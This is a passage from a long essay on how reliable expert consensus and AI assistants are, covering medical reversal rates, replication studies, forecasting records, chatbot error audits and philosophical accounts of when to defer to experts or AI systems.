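A medical reversal occurs when a better study finds that an established practice does not work or does harm. In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues looked for reversals in every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested one that doctors already used, and the rest examined something new. The established practice did no better than a lesser treatment in 146 of those 363 articles (40%) and did better in 138 (38%). The other 79 were inconclusive.

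It is tempting to conclude that 40% of what doctors do is useless, but researchers don't choose practices to test at random. Trials are expensive, and it is unethical to withhold a treatment that almost certainly works, so nobody runs a trial of setting broken legs. Researchers mostly test practices that somebody already doubts. Let *e* be the share of all practices that fail, and suppose researchers are *k* times as likely to test a failing practice as a sound one. Then

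reversal rate among tests = *ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*)

If only 10% of practices fail and *k* is 6, the rate is 0.6/1.5, or 40%. Nobody knows the real value of *k*. It could be below 1 in some fields, since a company has little reason to pay for a trial that might end sales of a profitable product.

Other samples give lower rates. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials. That is 13% of all the trials, or 24% after excluding the 1,373 that tested new practices. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applies a similar method to cancer journals.

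| Sample | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three leading journals, 2003–2017 (one of them only from 2011) | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Part of the difference comes from method. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted only randomised trials and dropped 19 candidates that systematic reviews contradicted. Of the remaining 396, reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive about 109, and 78 had no review.

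Some of these reversals also rest on much stronger evidence than others. In one trial, people who had just had a stroke were given compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. Clots formed in 10% of patients with the stockings and 10.5% of those without, and side effects occurred in 5% and 1%, so the stockings clearly failed. In another trial, women were offered yearly mammograms from about age 40. Their risk of dying from breast cancer was 0.83 times that of other women, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.04. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count this as a reversal because the interval is consistent with no effect, but it is also consistent with a reduction of about a third. The trial left the benefit unproven but did not rule it out.

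A reversal can also apply to only one use of a treatment. Hormone therapy is on the list because it failed to prevent chronic disease, but doctors still prescribe it for hot flashes.

### Influential studies and official guidelines

*Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) compared 49 clinical studies from 1990 to 2003, each cited more than 1,000 times, with later research that was larger or better controlled. Of the 45 studies that reported an effective treatment, later work contradicted 7, found a much weaker or more limited benefit for another 7, and confirmed 20. Nobody had seriously tested the other 11. Of the 34 that were tested, 14 (41%) failed at least partly.

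Five of the six studies without random assignment failed at least partly, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials. One of the six was the Nurses' Health Study's 1991 report on hormones and heart disease. Six studies is a small sample, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

Ioannidis also matched the famous studies with less cited ones from the same journals and years. Later work contradicted or weakened 10 of the 38 matched studies with a positive result, which is not significantly different from 14 of the 45 famous ones. Famous studies therefore don't seem especially likely to be contradicted or weakened, though some are.

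Official guidelines last longer than these figures might suggest. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) followed 619 of the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines, those for treatments that doctors should give. In the next edition, the guideline writers kept 495 (80%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9%) and left out 67 (11%). They may have left some out only because the points had become too obvious to print.

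According to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014), 448 of the recommendations came with a stated level of evidence. These lasted longer when the evidence was better:

| Evidence behind the recommendation | Kept in the next edition |
|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% |
| One randomised trial, or observational studies | 81.0% |
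| Expert opinion | 73.7% |

A heart patient can use the grade printed beside a recommendation to help judge how far to trust it. Advice based on opinion weakened or disappeared 26% of the time, nearly three times as often as advice based on several trials.

How long a recommendation lasts is still a poor measure of whether it is correct. The same count applied to childcare manuals from the 1960s and 1970s would probably have shown that advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts lasted well from one edition to the next. New evidence was seldom the reason the heart guidelines changed. Penn Today reports that many downgrades seemed to come from experts reading the existing research differently. Some of the original recommendations were presumably too confident for the evidence then available, which a careful reader could have noticed at the time.

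### Repeating published findings

Social scientists have checked published results by repeating the studies. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), part of the US-funded SCORE project, is the largest recent attempt. It tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to psychology. A replication counted as successful if it gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, which happened for 49% of the papers and 55% of the claims. For about 10% of the papers, the new result was significant in the opposite direction.

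The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation explained, which fell from about 6% to 1%. A finding can therefore replicate and still be too small to affect a decision.

A safer reading of these results is that reported effects are often too large, not that half of social science is false. The SCORE teams repeated only positive results, which tend to include lucky overestimates, and a replication can miss a real effect or differ from the original in an important way. The teams tried 13 definitions of success, which gave rates from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, argues that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle the question. Methods that pool the two and correct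 for likely bias in the original found evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, although the pooled effects were much closer in size to the replications than to the originals.

Outsiders often can't check the original analysis either. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data was available for only 24% of 600 papers. SCORE teams repeated the original analysis on the same data for 143 papers and got at least roughly the same result for 74%, and precisely the same result for 54%. In another part of the project, at least five analysts per paper each chose their own reasonable method of analysing the original data. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time.

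Newer papers may not be much easier to check. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Teams could fully reproduce 58% from the articles' final datasets, but only 28% from the raw data. They usually struggled to work out how the original researchers had cleaned the data and whom they had excluded. The results may still be right, but readers have to trust steps that others could not repeat.

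All these rates are for single studies or practices. A consensus normally rests on many studies, so it should be wrong less often, though philosophers disagree about how much less.

### Whether a firm consensus is ever overturned

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued against the view that mature sciences succeed because their theories are roughly true and that each new theory keeps most of what the old one got right. He listed theories that had worked well but were false, including the theories that heat is a fluid and that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether.

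Others built a broader argument, the pessimistic induction, on such examples. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains the argument, history is full of successful theories that scientists later abandoned, so today's successful theories will probably be abandoned too. Laudan's list alone can't support that conclusion, because it includes a dozen or so failures but no count of the successful theories that survived, much as a list of medical reversals doesn't count the treatments that worked.

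The argument also treats a theory as something scientists either keep or discard whole, when in practice they usually keep part of it. The philosopher John Worrall pointed out in 1989 that physicists abandoned the ether but kept the equations Augustin Fresnel had derived with its help. Similarly, physicists corrected Millikan's value for the electron's charge by 0.6% without rejecting the existence of electrons. Someone who asks an assistant a practical question mostly needs the parts that scientists keep.

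Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, thinks it is possible to tell in advance which scientific claims will last. *What is future-proof science?*, the first chapter of his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), proposes two conditions. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to call the claim an established fact, and their community must be large, international and diverse. He writes that in the history of science "no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned". A layperson can use the rule without understanding the evidence, because scientists only reach that level of agreement when there is a huge amount of evidence.

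The best evidence in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* comes from cases in which scientists agreed about something they could not see and later built instruments that showed it. Its examples are the ring shape of the benzene molecule and the double helix of DNA. These are good tests because the instruments could have shown that the consensus was wrong.

However, the strength of the evidence for "never" depends on how many claims have met the conditions. If *n* independent claims have met them and none has failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is 10% for 30 claims and 0.1% for 3,000. A textbook contains thousands of agreed facts, but facts about DNA, for example, tend to be right or wrong together, so the effective number of independent claims is smaller. Many textbook facts are also recent and have had little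 time to fail.

Vickers concluded that the old belief that continents stay in place, which looks like an obvious counterexample, met neither condition. The survey by Nitecki and colleagues supports him on the 95% condition. If 22% of American geologists had accepted continental drift before 1961, at most 78% of them could have called fixed continents a fact, and Americans were unusually hostile to drift.

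That survey is weaker evidence about the 1930s. Many of the 22% may have changed their minds in the 1950s, when the magnetic evidence appeared, so American agreement in 1935 could have been close to 95%. The claim would then fail only because the community has to be international, and geologists in South Africa and parts of Europe disagreed. An American student who read the standard textbooks and asked several professors could easily have thought both conditions were met.

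A correct theory can also take a long time to pass the 95% test. In the same survey, about 87% of American geologists accepted drift by 1977, roughly a decade after the evidence had become overwhelming, so drift would still have failed the test among them. This does not refute Vickers, who claims only that whatever passes is safe, not that whatever fails is doubtful. But expert agreement is well short of 95% on many of the questions people want advice about, and the rule does not help with those.

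A more serious problem is that nobody has defined "diverse". Branch (2024), in a review of Peter Vickers's *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, points to 19th-century physics, where relativity and quantum mechanics later replaced the leading ideas. Vickers answers that about 99% of those physicists were men, so their community was not diverse, and admits this may look like a "cheap" way out. Branch agrees that it does, because Vickers never shows that a mostly male community lacked diverse perspectives on physics. If defenders of the rule can call a community insufficiently diverse after its consensus fails, no failure will count against the rule.

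Scientists also differ in how willing they are to use words like "fact" and "true". Branch gives the example of the palaeontologist Kevin Padian, a keen defender of evolution, who worried at length about a book title that called evolution true. This kind of reluctance alone could keep a survey result below 95%.

Vickers has begun to measure agreement directly. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* describes a survey designed to take ten seconds. It was answered by 6,807 scientists, or 33.9% of those invited by email, a high rate for this kind of survey. The scientists who didn't answer may hold different views. If 95% of respondents agreed with a claim but only 80% of the others did, agreement among everyone invited would be about 85%.

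### Forecasts

Experts have a worse record predicting events than describing existing facts. The best-known evidence comes from psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports on 284 people who made a living by commenting on or advising about politics and economics. Over about two decades, Tetlock asked them to estimate the probabilities of future events, such as the fall of a government. On average, their forecasts were little more accurate than assigning every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

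Tetlock's result is a reason to doubt a political scientist's prediction of the next election, but not what they say about the last one. They may still know a great deal about how a parliament works.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The public and the "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but his own forecast was also too low. He predicted that models would score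 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

Here, unlike in Tetlock's study, specialists beat the generalists. But these forecasts all concerned one technology over one short period. If progress was unexpectedly fast, everyone who had expected an ordinary pace would have been wrong on dozens of questions at once. The results are therefore closer to one observation than to dozens, and if progress had been slower over those 18 months, the company leaders might have done worst.

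Researchers have compared how well AI systems and people predict whether a published finding will replicate. In the SCORE project, two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures, according to the Center for Open Science. None of three automated methods was consistently effective. Andrew Tyner, one of the project's scientists, called the AI predictions "still not that impressive" (New York Times, 2026).

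SCORE began in 2019, so its automated methods are a weak guide to current ones. A later public competition gives a better idea. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the finding replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* gives the results of three rounds, the last published in August 2026.

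| Round | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the claims rated likeliest (top fifth) | Replication rate of those rated least likely (bottom fifth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

By the second round, the systems could distinguish strong findings from weak ones. They still could in the third, but nearly half the teams would have scored at least as well by answering 50% for every claim, mainly because their systems were overconfident. The claims the systems rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. The third round had only 41 claims, so some of the decline may be due to chance. People and machines in these studies judged different claims and were scored differently, so the exact gap between them is unknown, but the results suggest that people had the more dependable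 record on this task.

### How often assistants give wrong answers

A widely reported audit of chatbots is already out of date. In the study, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, two experts rated answers to health questions from five popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok (HealthDay, 2026). They judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, or 49.6% in all. But the researchers collected the answers in February 2025, and companies have replaced those models several times since.

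The researchers deliberately chose subjects that attract misinformation, just as medical researchers choose doubtful treatments for trials, so 49.6% was not the chatbots' error rate on health in general, even at the time. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, possibly because good sources on vaccines are plentiful while much writing about diet and sport is bad. If so, the chatbots inherited many of their errors from their sources. Chatbots also invented references, and none produced a fully accurate reference list. Citing a nonexistent paper is a transmission error rather than an inherited one, since no source contained it.

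Error rates in more recent tests vary widely by task. GPT-5.6 Sol was clinically wrong on 8.4% of revisions to medical guidelines when given the new evidence, while the older GPT-5, answering from memory, missed the current advice 29% of the time. Leading models also differ widely in how often they guess at obscure facts. These tests all concentrate on hard, obscure or recently changed material. Errors should be far less common on simple questions, such as why the sky is blue, and more common when users leave out half of their symptoms.

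Neither assistants nor doctors have a single error rate. Comparing experts with assistants would require both to answer the same random sample of questions people really ask, and judges who did not know who gave each answer. The judges would also have to know the correct answers. If they marked against the current consensus, they would count errors the assistant had picked up from it as correct, and the assistant would look more accurate than it was.

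### Inherited errors and an assistant's own

An invented example shows how the two kinds of error add up. Suppose the expert consensus is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and an assistant repeats the consensus 95% of the time. When the assistant departs from the consensus, it is right 10% of the time.

| | Consensus right (900 questions) | Consensus wrong (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant repeats it | 855 right | 95 wrong |
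| Assistant departs from it | 45 wrong | 5 right |

The assistant answers 860 questions correctly, or 86%. Of its 14 percentage points of error, 9.5 come from repeating the experts' errors and 4.5 are its own. Checking its answers against the best expert sources would therefore miss more than two thirds of its mistakes. A developer who eliminated every departure from the experts would raise accuracy only to 90%.

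Ten percent is the best success rate this assistant could expect if it departed from the consensus at random, because the consensus is wrong on only one question in ten. If it departed only where the experts were mistaken, all 50 departures could be corrections, and it would then be right on 95% of questions.

### How often a rival theory is right

The fact that experts are sometimes wrong is much weaker support for any particular alternative than people often assume. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 consensus claims are false, and that each of the 1,000 has five rivals, with at most one of the six claims being true. The 900 true claims then have no true rivals, and the 100 false claims have at most one each. So at most 100 of the 5,000 rivals, or 2%, are true, even though the experts are wrong 10% of the time.

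The real chance that a given rival is right is probably lower. Sometimes every existing rival is wrong too, as when Rosenow blamed ulcers on streptococci from the mouth. Popular subjects also attract many more than five alternatives, and with fifty rivals to each claim the limit falls to 0.2%. Even if the consensus were proven false, five equally plausible rivals would each have at most a 20% chance of being right.

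These are starting estimates, made before looking at the evidence for a particular rival view. By 1993, several good trials supported the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, so its chance of being right was far above 2%. If the only support for a rival view is that experts have been wrong before, the starting estimate doesn't change.

When an established medical practice is overturned, the better alternative is often to do less. Prasad and colleagues counted 146 reversals, and in each, an established practice turned out to be no better than a lesser one. Patients who doubt a treatment therefore have better reason to ask whether they need it than to replace it with an outsider's cure.

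## Rules for trusting a source, tested on the cases

Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several rules for deciding when to believe an expert. The eight cases offer a way to test them.

| Case | Kind of error | What an outsider could have noticed | Years to correction | Who corrected it | Would an assistant repeating the authorities have been wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron's charge | One wrong input in every calculation | Nothing until 1928, then a higher X-ray value | About 20 | Physicists using X-rays | Yes, by 0.6% |
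| Continental drift | Rejecting a theory because its mechanism failed | Geologists who knew the southern rocks disagreed | About 50 | Geophysicists and oceanographers | Yes |
| Babies sleeping on their fronts | Untested advice, and nobody pooling the studies | Manuals disagreed and gave very little data | About 35 | Epidemiologists | Yes |
| Stomach ulcers | Inferring the cause from a treatment that worked | Ulcers came back when patients stopped the drugs | 10 from the 1984 paper | A pathologist and a trainee, then trials by others | Yes, about the cause |
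| Hormone therapy | Confounding, then stretching one trial to all women | Women in the early studies chose the drug; those in the trial averaged 63 | 11, then 23 | A randomised trial, then reanalysis | Yes, both times |
| Airborne COVID-19 | Borrowing a size limit from a different question | Other health agencies advised airborne precautions | Under 2 | Aerosol scientists | Yes |
| CDC page on autism | Officials bypassing their specialists | A footnote about a political agreement | None after 1 year | Nobody yet | Yes if it repeated the CDC, no if it repeated the specialists |
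| Mathematical conjectures | A reasonable guess that was false | The word "conjecture" | 80 for unit distances | AI models, with mathematicians checking | Only if it stated the guess as fact |

An assistant that repeated the authorities would have been wrong in almost every row, but only because the table lists cases in which authorities erred. Most expert claims hold up, and someone who distrusted every authority would have avoided these errors but also refused effective treatments such as insulin. A good rule has to cast more doubt on the claims in the table than on the Riemann hypothesis or the finding that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism.

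Specialists made most of the corrections, often from a neighbouring field and with a method the original authorities had not used. No outsider settled any of these questions by reading alone. But readers could often have seen that the authorities were too confident. The childcare manuals contained hardly any data, the report on the 2002 hormone trial included the women's ages, and the WHO mentioned in its brief that other agencies disagreed. Noticing overconfidence is much easier than finding the right answer, so it is fairer to judge a rule by whether it would have lowered a reader's confidence than by whether it would have led them to the truth.

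### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Hardwig had described the layperson's trust as blind. Goldman replies that people who cannot judge an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's, and he lists five sources of evidence they can use.

| Kind of evidence | A case where it would have helped | A case where it would have failed |
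|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | COVID-19: critics answered the WHO's points one by one | Drift in 1926: Wegener had no good answer about the force |
| Agreement from other experts | CDC page: researchers in several countries contradicted it | Ulcers in 1984: most specialists blamed acid |
| Credentials and other experts' appraisals | CDC page: political appointees devised the change | COVID-19: the WHO's advisers were distinguished doctors |
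| Interests and biases | CDC page: the footnote disclosed a political agreement | Electron's charge: nobody stood to gain from a low value |
| Track record | COVID-19: specialists had wrongly doubted that tuberculosis and measles were airborne | Electron's charge: physicists had an excellent record |

Novices can seldom judge an expert's argument directly, because only experts can check most of its premises. But novices can notice whether one expert rebuts every point while the other never does. That is some evidence that the first knows more, though Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only reflect practice at debating. The Quebec judge who ruled on respirators used much the same method, and it worked. The method would have misled someone following the continental drift debate in 1926, unless they saw that Jeffreys had refuted Wegener's explanation of how continents move, not the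 claim that they move.

The argument about agreement is more exact. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim H. Their agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

Here P(X | H) is the probability that X believes the claim if it is true. The second bracket compares how often Y agrees with X when X is right and when X is wrong. If Y follows X equally often in both cases, the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for the claim, even if Y follows X only 40% of the time.

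In an invented example, X believes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so X's belief in a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 3. Agreement from a colleague who judges separately and equally well raises the multiplier to 9, while agreement from one who just copies X leaves it at 3. If the colleague instead reads X's reasoning critically, and endorses 90% of X's true claims but half of the false ones, agreement raises the multiplier to 5.4. The earlier formula for correlated errors applies to averages of numbers, while this calculation also covers yes-or-no questions.

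Critical readers matter because experts rarely repeat one another's work from scratch. Mathematicians who had expected Erdős to be right checked the AI proof that he was wrong. Their agreement was strong evidence for the proof, even though they all read the same one. Authors who repeated Spock's point about vomit added almost no evidence for it.

Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs as evidence that interests can affect a source's conclusions. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A gap that large justifies some suspicion, but a source with a motive to mislead can still be right. Companies profited from acid blockers, for example, and the drugs did heal ulcers.

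Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something that others do not. But Millikan and the American geologists had good records too. A good record is a sound reason to trust someone by default, but it does not show which of their claims is wrong. For COVID-19, track records helped only people who looked at the specialists' record on airborne disease in particular.

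These five kinds of evidence work best on the CDC page, where the source was at fault. They work much less well on honest errors by the best-placed people, which make up most of the cases. *Misplaced trust in expertise* illustrates the difference with two astronomers. Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on Mars in 1877, and his observations were reasonable by the standards of the time. Percival Lowell then insisted that aliens had dug irrigation ditches there, a claim that trained astronomers recognised as unwarranted. A careful reader could have avoided Lowell's error by checking what other astronomers thought, but could not have avoided Schiaparelli's without better telescopes.

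The same paper describes "epistemic trespassers", who give authoritative advice outside their own field. The WHO's advisers arguably did this when they judged how droplets move through air, though few people in 2020 would have thought that a question about infection lay outside an infection specialist's field. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, casting doubt on whether the whole approach reliably leads novices to better-justified judgements.

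### Whether an expert's word should replace one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski proposes a stricter form of deference. Once people recognise an authority, its belief should replace their own reasons on the question instead of adding to them. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, people must first conscientiously judge that beliefs they take from the authority are more likely to survive their own later reflection than beliefs they work out alone. Zagzebski argues that such deference is compatible with intellectual autonomy because conscientious self-government requires it.

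The usual argument for replacing one's own reasons with an expert's judgment is that deferring only some of the time loses accuracy. Suppose an expert gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, a layperson gets 60%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 42% of questions, and the expert will be right in six out of seven of those disagreements. A layperson who overrules the expert in a third of them, chosen at random, will be right on only 80% of all questions.

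But a layperson who weighed the reasons properly would do no worse than one who replaced their own reasons with the expert's word. Starting from even odds, the expert's word multiplies the odds of an answer by 9, and the layperson's hunch multiplies them by only 1.5. When the two disagree, the hunch lowers confidence in the expert's answer from 90% to 86%, so that answer is still the more likely one. Weighing therefore leads to a different answer from replacing only when the layperson has an unusually strong reason of their own.

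*Preemptive Authority*, which defends Zagzebski's side, quotes Jennifer Lackey's objection that people who have set aside their own reasons cannot rationally reject even an outrageous statement from an authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, summarises another of her objections, that people raised to trust the leaders of an irrational community would discard the reasons that might have led them to question those leaders. Lackey adds the danger of an expert who preys on those who defer in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021).

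Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, also raises a problem for the idea of an expert. Goldman's definition requires experts to have extensive knowledge of their subject. If disagreement between equally good judges undermines knowledge, a field whose best judges disagree may have no experts on the disputed question. Geology in 1937 could be an example, when du Toit disagreed with most American specialists.

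Defenders can reply that people should set aside only their reasons for believing a particular answer and keep their reasons for doubting the source. According to Lange, the philosophers Constantin and Grundmann hold a version of this view. This view would let a parent discount the CDC page because of how officials changed it. But it would not have helped anyone with the honest errors, since Millikan and Jeffreys gave outsiders no reason to doubt their competence.

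In these cases, laypeople had few useful reasons of their own to discard. Nobody outside physics had a view on the electron's charge. Zagzebski's rule would also have protected people whose own reasons were bad, such as parents who noticed signs of autism soon after a vaccination and concluded that the vaccine had caused them. The teachers in British Columbia who opened windows are the clearest counterexample, because they were right and the officials who had the windows screwed shut were wrong. But even the teachers did not need to reject the official view to act sensibly, because opening a window has little downside.

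### When experience produces expertise

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, ask when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying flawed judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other skilled practitioners. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the professional must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

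Nurses who look after newborns in intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Long-term political forecasters meet neither condition. A person's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions because it depends more on the consistency of their information than on its quality. Kahneman and Klein note that people tend to be overconfident when their evidence is "redundant and flimsy", as it was across childcare manuals in 1965.

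Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century doctor had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He did not wash his hands, so he infected the patients and his hunches came true. Parents who put babies to sleep on their fronts faced a milder version of this problem, since they saw their babies sleep longer but almost never saw one die.

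Doctors who prescribed hormones had a similar difficulty, because they could see hot flashes improve but couldn't see the effect on the heart. Based on the 2002 trial's figures, a doctor with 200 women on the combined pill for five years would expect 3.7 cases of heart disease instead of 3.0, and nobody could detect that difference from experience.

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts and poor at spotting fraud. Ulcer specialists saw quickly that acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, but they learned little from this about the cause. Mathematicians often learn fairly soon whether a proof contains a mistake, but a guess about a famous problem may not be settled for eighty years.

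The rule would not have caught the error in Millikan's value for the electron's charge. Kahneman and Klein cite a list of occupations in which researchers have found real expertise, and it includes physicists. Millikan worked in a very regular environment, but his feedback on the viscosity of air came from other measurements that were also too low. The rule doesn't help with the CDC page either, because the specialists' skill was not the problem.

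The rule also raises doubts about true claims. No pediatrician can tell from experience that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, but the finding is still trustworthy because it rests on large studies. When practitioners could not have seen an outcome themselves, a sensible way to use the rule is to ask whether anyone has counted it.

Something similar may be true of AI models. Human ratings give a model feedback on whether people approve of an answer, while a proof checker gives feedback on whether a proof is valid. This could partly explain why models are stronger at mathematics than at open-ended research.

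### When to defer to an AI system

Lange argues that some AI systems are already "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning they are reliably better placed than their users in a particular domain. Even so, their output should not simply replace a user's reasons, because Lackey's and other objections apply more strongly to AI. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered whatever they know. They also cannot see it hesitate the way a doctor might. This last point is a little overstated, because some models now often decline questions they cannot answer, though others mostly guess.

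Under Lange's rule, users defer to such a system by default, except when the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, when it shows signs of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when they have evidence that it has probably missed. One can test the rule by imagining, for each period, an assistant that repeated the authorities of the day.

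Disagreement among authorities would have been the most useful warning sign. It would have led users to doubt the assistant about continental drift, infant sleeping position, COVID-19, the CDC page and, after 1928, the electron's charge. It would not have warned them about the electron's charge before then, or about ulcers in the 1970s. It could also do harm, because a parent who gives the CDC as much weight as all autism research would suspend judgment on a well-supported finding. Disagreement between two assistants is more informative than agreement, because assistants often make the same mistakes, but when their answers are incompatible, at least one must be wrong.

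The warning about domains works for a program that reads one kind of scan, but it is hard to apply to a general assistant, which answers questions on all subjects even though nobody has validated it on most of them. Lange accepts that few current systems qualify as authorities, and gives medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical testing as an example of those that come close.

Signs of recurring error would help with hormone therapy, since tests have found that models sometimes give outdated medical advice. But such tests would not reveal an error shared by the experts running them. Evidence the system missed is valuable when, for example, a patient knows about a blood clot that never came up in the conversation. But most people with a mistaken theory also think they have something the experts missed, as Allan Brooks did.

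In Lange's theory, an AI's answer is one reason that users combine with their own. His rule is in some tension with this, because it allows them only to defer or withhold deference. A user who learns that one respected specialist disagrees should usually become somewhat less confident, not start over.

The rule also assumes that someone can establish that a system is reliable. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* points out that agreement with expert consensus is not good evidence that a system tracks the truth, because the consensus may be wrong. Experts also tend to reach firm agreement on easier questions first. One of Vickers's examples of a fact that will last is that the Sun is a star, and an assistant that gets such questions right may still do badly on disputed ones. Developers can avoid judging a system by current opinion only where something else settles the answer, such as a proof checker,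 a later trial or the outcome of a forecast.

### Why the usual cues fail with chatbots

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, examines five ways people ordinarily judge claims they find online and argues that none of them works on claims from a chatbot.

People look for an established authority, but Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one, because it models what people write and has no independent connection to the world they write about. People also notice whether the author writes like a specialist. This is normally some evidence of knowledge, but a chatbot can write like a physicist even when the physics is wrong. They also ask whether a claim is plausible, which still helps them reject absurd answers, but a plausible answer may be a guess that the chatbot has not marked as one.

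People also test a source on what they already know. Magnus asked ChatGPT about a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and got a fairly good answer. But when he asked about a closely related thesis that appears in only a handful of papers, the answers were often terrible. Lastly, people compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that anyone who also consults traditional sources might as well skip the chatbot.

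His examples date from 2023, and some of his argument is out of date. In one example, two lawyers were fined for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had told one of them that the cases were in legal databases, which it couldn't search. Assistants can now search for documents and link to them, so a user can read the source instead of relying on the assistant's word. Consulting the chatbot is still useful because it may find the right source in seconds. The claim that a chatbot's output is always indifferent to truth matters less when the user can check that output. For example, the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is correct regardless of how Claude is connected to the world.

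The warning about style has held up better. When researchers told ChatGPT to rely on fringe physics papers, the non-physicists among them could not tell its answers from real physics.

Human experts, too, can be right where a user can check them and wrong elsewhere. A nurse in 2020 could have confirmed that infection specialists were right about handwashing and treatment, and still have been misled about droplets. This case counts against Magnus's argument that it would be a coincidence if an ordinary source stopped being reliable exactly where the user's knowledge ends. If Kahneman and Klein are right that uneven skill is normal among experts, chatbots differ from human professionals in degree.

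Other critics also deny that models can be authorities. Marchal and colleagues mention several philosophers, including Freiman and Miller, who hold that AI systems do not have justified beliefs or communicative intentions in the way people do. Lange replies that since some AI systems seem to serve as authorities already, theories that require an authority to have beliefs must be wrong. This reply is weak because people can treat something as an authority by mistake.

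According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. A thermometer has no beliefs, and people rely on it because someone has checked it against a standard. Similarly, a good record on similar questions could justify relying on an AI assistant, whether or not it has beliefs.

The critics have a stronger point about sincerity. When a doctor says something without hedging, a patient can usually infer that the doctor believes it, but the same inference doesn't hold for an AI assistant, because its confident tone may come from training on ratings of its answers.

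General distrust of chatbots is too blunt a rule for the eight cases. It would have protected users from an assistant that repeated the WHO's denial, but it would also lead them to reject a correct answer about vaccines and autism. Magnus ends with a more useful rule, that people should trust a chatbot only for a reason they can explain clearly. Two such reasons are "Lean accepted the proof, and experts checked the statement" and "I opened the review it cited, and the review supports the answer."

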